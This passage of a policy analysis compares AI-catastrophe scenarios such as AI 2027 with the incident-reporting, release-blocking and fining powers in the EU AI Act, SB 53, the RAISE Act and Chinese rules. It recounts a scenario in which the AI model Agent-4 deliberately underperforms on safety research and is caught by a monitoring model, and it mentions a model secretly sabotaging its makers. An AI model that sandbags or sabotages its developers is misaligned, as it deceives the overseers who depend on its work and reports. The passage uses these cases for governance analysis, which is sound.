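This also matters for the pairwise comparison in morphological analysis. Suppose experts must judge whether "strong enforcement" can coexist with "an AI arms race". An expert who thinks of fines may answer yes, because a government can fine a company and still want it to win. An expert who thinks of halted training runs will probably answer no. Whether the combination stays in then depends on which meaning most of the experts had in mind. Three or four narrower settings, such as "can inspect models" and "can stop internal use", would avoid this problem but make the model larger.

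### Four events tested against the laws

Scenario writers often have a regulator do one of four things. The table gives a short answer for each law.

| Event | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns of an incident within days | On paper, if the Act covers the model | Sometimes, usually within 15 days | Sometimes, within 72 hours | Yes for illegal content; otherwise unclear |
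| Blocks a release | Possibly | No | No | Yes, for a public service |
| Halts a training run | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Fines a laboratory enough to change its conduct | Yes, if the fine is near the maximum | No | No | Only over personal data |

**Learning of an incident.** In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses an older model, Agent-3, to monitor Agent-4. In September 2027, Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been underperforming on purpose. OpenBrain's safety researchers describe the finding in an internal memo, and the public learns of it in October, when a whistleblower leaks the memo to a newspaper.

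Kokotajlo and colleagues published the story before California or New York had passed their laws, which would change this part of it. Deception of this kind could count as a critical safety incident in both states. OpenBrain has its office in San Francisco, so it might have to send California a confidential report within 15 days of discovering the incident. Its managers would probably reply that the evidence was circumstantial and that they hadn't "discovered" anything yet. If the model had a link to New York, that state's rule would be harder to avoid, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72-hour deadline. In an updated story, state officials could therefore learn about Agent-4 at around the same time as the newspaper's journalists, but they still couldn't make OpenBrain stop using it.

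The AI Office would be less likely to hear of an incident. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, but OpenBrain has never offered Agent-4 in the EU. A developer may also stay silent despite a duty to report, as OpenAI did about its May 2026 incident.

**Blocking a release.** In July 2027, OpenBrain gives a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, to outside evaluators a week before launch. After one of them trains it further on biological weapons data, it produces alarmingly good instructions for amateurs. OpenBrain releases it anyway. The model resists attempts to get around its safeguards when it runs on the company's servers, so it would be dangerous mainly if someone stole the weights.

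Chinese officials could keep a model like this from the public, but their usual tests would probably miss the problem, because they put questions to the finished chatbot and this one would refuse to answer the dangerous questions. The Commission can demand the weights, so its experts could repeat the evaluators' experiment, but the courts may not uphold its power to block a first release. With only a week, the evaluators would have to alert the AI Office at once, and the Office would have to act on a test it hadn't run. Even if the Office blocked the release in the EU, OpenBrain could launch in the United States on schedule.

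In California and New York, the Attorney General would need a broken promise or a false statement to take to court.

The scenarios and the laws differ most on halting a training run. In *AI 2027* the government stops rival projects through a deal with their owners, and *AI 2040* relies on an agreement between two superpowers. The four laws provide almost no comparable power. At most, the EU's power to demand safeguards might extend to training, if the courts accepted the Commission's view of when the AI Act applies. The Chinese government could surely stop a training run by means other than its AI rules, so a state's power shouldn't be judged from its AI rules alone.

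The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter to an AI company, but a much smaller one might not be. "Silicon Blackmail" raises the possibility that a company would threaten to leave Europe instead of paying.

Suppose a laboratory earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and its sales are steady. The largest possible fine is 3 per cent of a year's worldwide revenue. If the laboratory left, it would lose that much revenue in 0.03 ÷ 0.2 = 0.15 years, or about 55 days. Lost profit would add up more slowly, but leaving would still be a very expensive way to avoid one fine. A threat to leave is more believable against a permanent rule that raises the company's costs everywhere. In the scenario, the EU gives in because it fears for its own businesses and jobs. Perhaps the table should include a row for this fear.

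### State action outside the four laws

Governments can also pressure laboratories in other ways, and in the United States some of these have had more effect than the frontier laws. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep the company's products out of military purchasing. The designation followed a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

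*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in September. The court voted two to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under another law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

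This would count as a strong state on most scenario scales, but the government used its strength against a company that wanted to limit how the military used its model. A scenario's enforcement setting therefore needs to specify what the state is enforcing. The case also suggests that scenario writers underrate the government's power as a customer. In *AI 2027*, the government's influence over OpenBrain also comes from a contract, although the two sides mostly get along.

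In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, after the companies told the government about weaknesses their models had found. The NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. None of the four laws clearly lets a regulator order such a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. A request from a security agency can evidently influence a company, even if the company follows only part of it.

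Much federal testing of American models is also voluntary. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate models before release, and presents them as building blocks for a future law. Until Congress passes one, a laboratory can leave a voluntary partnership whenever it wants.

Scenario writers mention the Defense Production Act more often than any other power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the act might let the government bring the development of highly advanced AI into a single project under its direct control. The act lets a president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate materials, services and facilities, but its separate power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A president could argue that giving one company's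 computing power to another is only an allocation, while the companies would argue that it is a seizure. In *AI 2027*, the companies agree to the transfer, so this dispute does not arise.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop whose participants thought the US government was unlikely to compel a company to build the first AI system at a specified, very advanced level. They gave this a 3 per cent chance, compared with 34 per cent for a government-led project building it. The 34 per cent estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 11 to 61 per cent.

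### Could scenarios assume new emergency powers?

A scenario set in 2028 can fairly assume enforcement powers that the law of 2026 lacks, because governments often take new powers in a crisis. It is more plausible that several governments would pass new laws after a disaster than that none would. Several proposals already exist. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development the same day, and California's governor has endorsed emergency shutdowns. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes that another federal draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year.

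Legislators can write an enforcement power much faster than an agency can learn to use it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that the institutions to govern very powerful AI will take years to build, so societies can't wait until the technology arrives to start building them. The EU's experience supports this argument. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later, and its safety team is still small. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* finds the same mismatch across its scenarios, including those where AI progresses slowly.

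Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes a similar objection to the most demanding scenario. The plan would account for about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power and move from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in roughly three years. Yet according to the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist, and core work on inspections has not started or is behind schedule. Supporters could answer that a frightened government would spend far more than anyone spends now. That might shorten the work, but inspectors from rival countries would still have to trust each other's equipment.

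Whether an emergency power is believable therefore depends on what officials would have to do with it. They could order a known company to switch off a known model with only a legal text, an address and someone willing to sign. To decide whether a model was secretly sabotaging its makers, they would need experts, access and time. In *AI 2027*, the decisive argument about Agent-4 happens within weeks of the discovery. Officials could issue an emergency order in that time but couldn't set up a new inspectorate, and they would have to rely largely on what OpenBrain's own staff told them.
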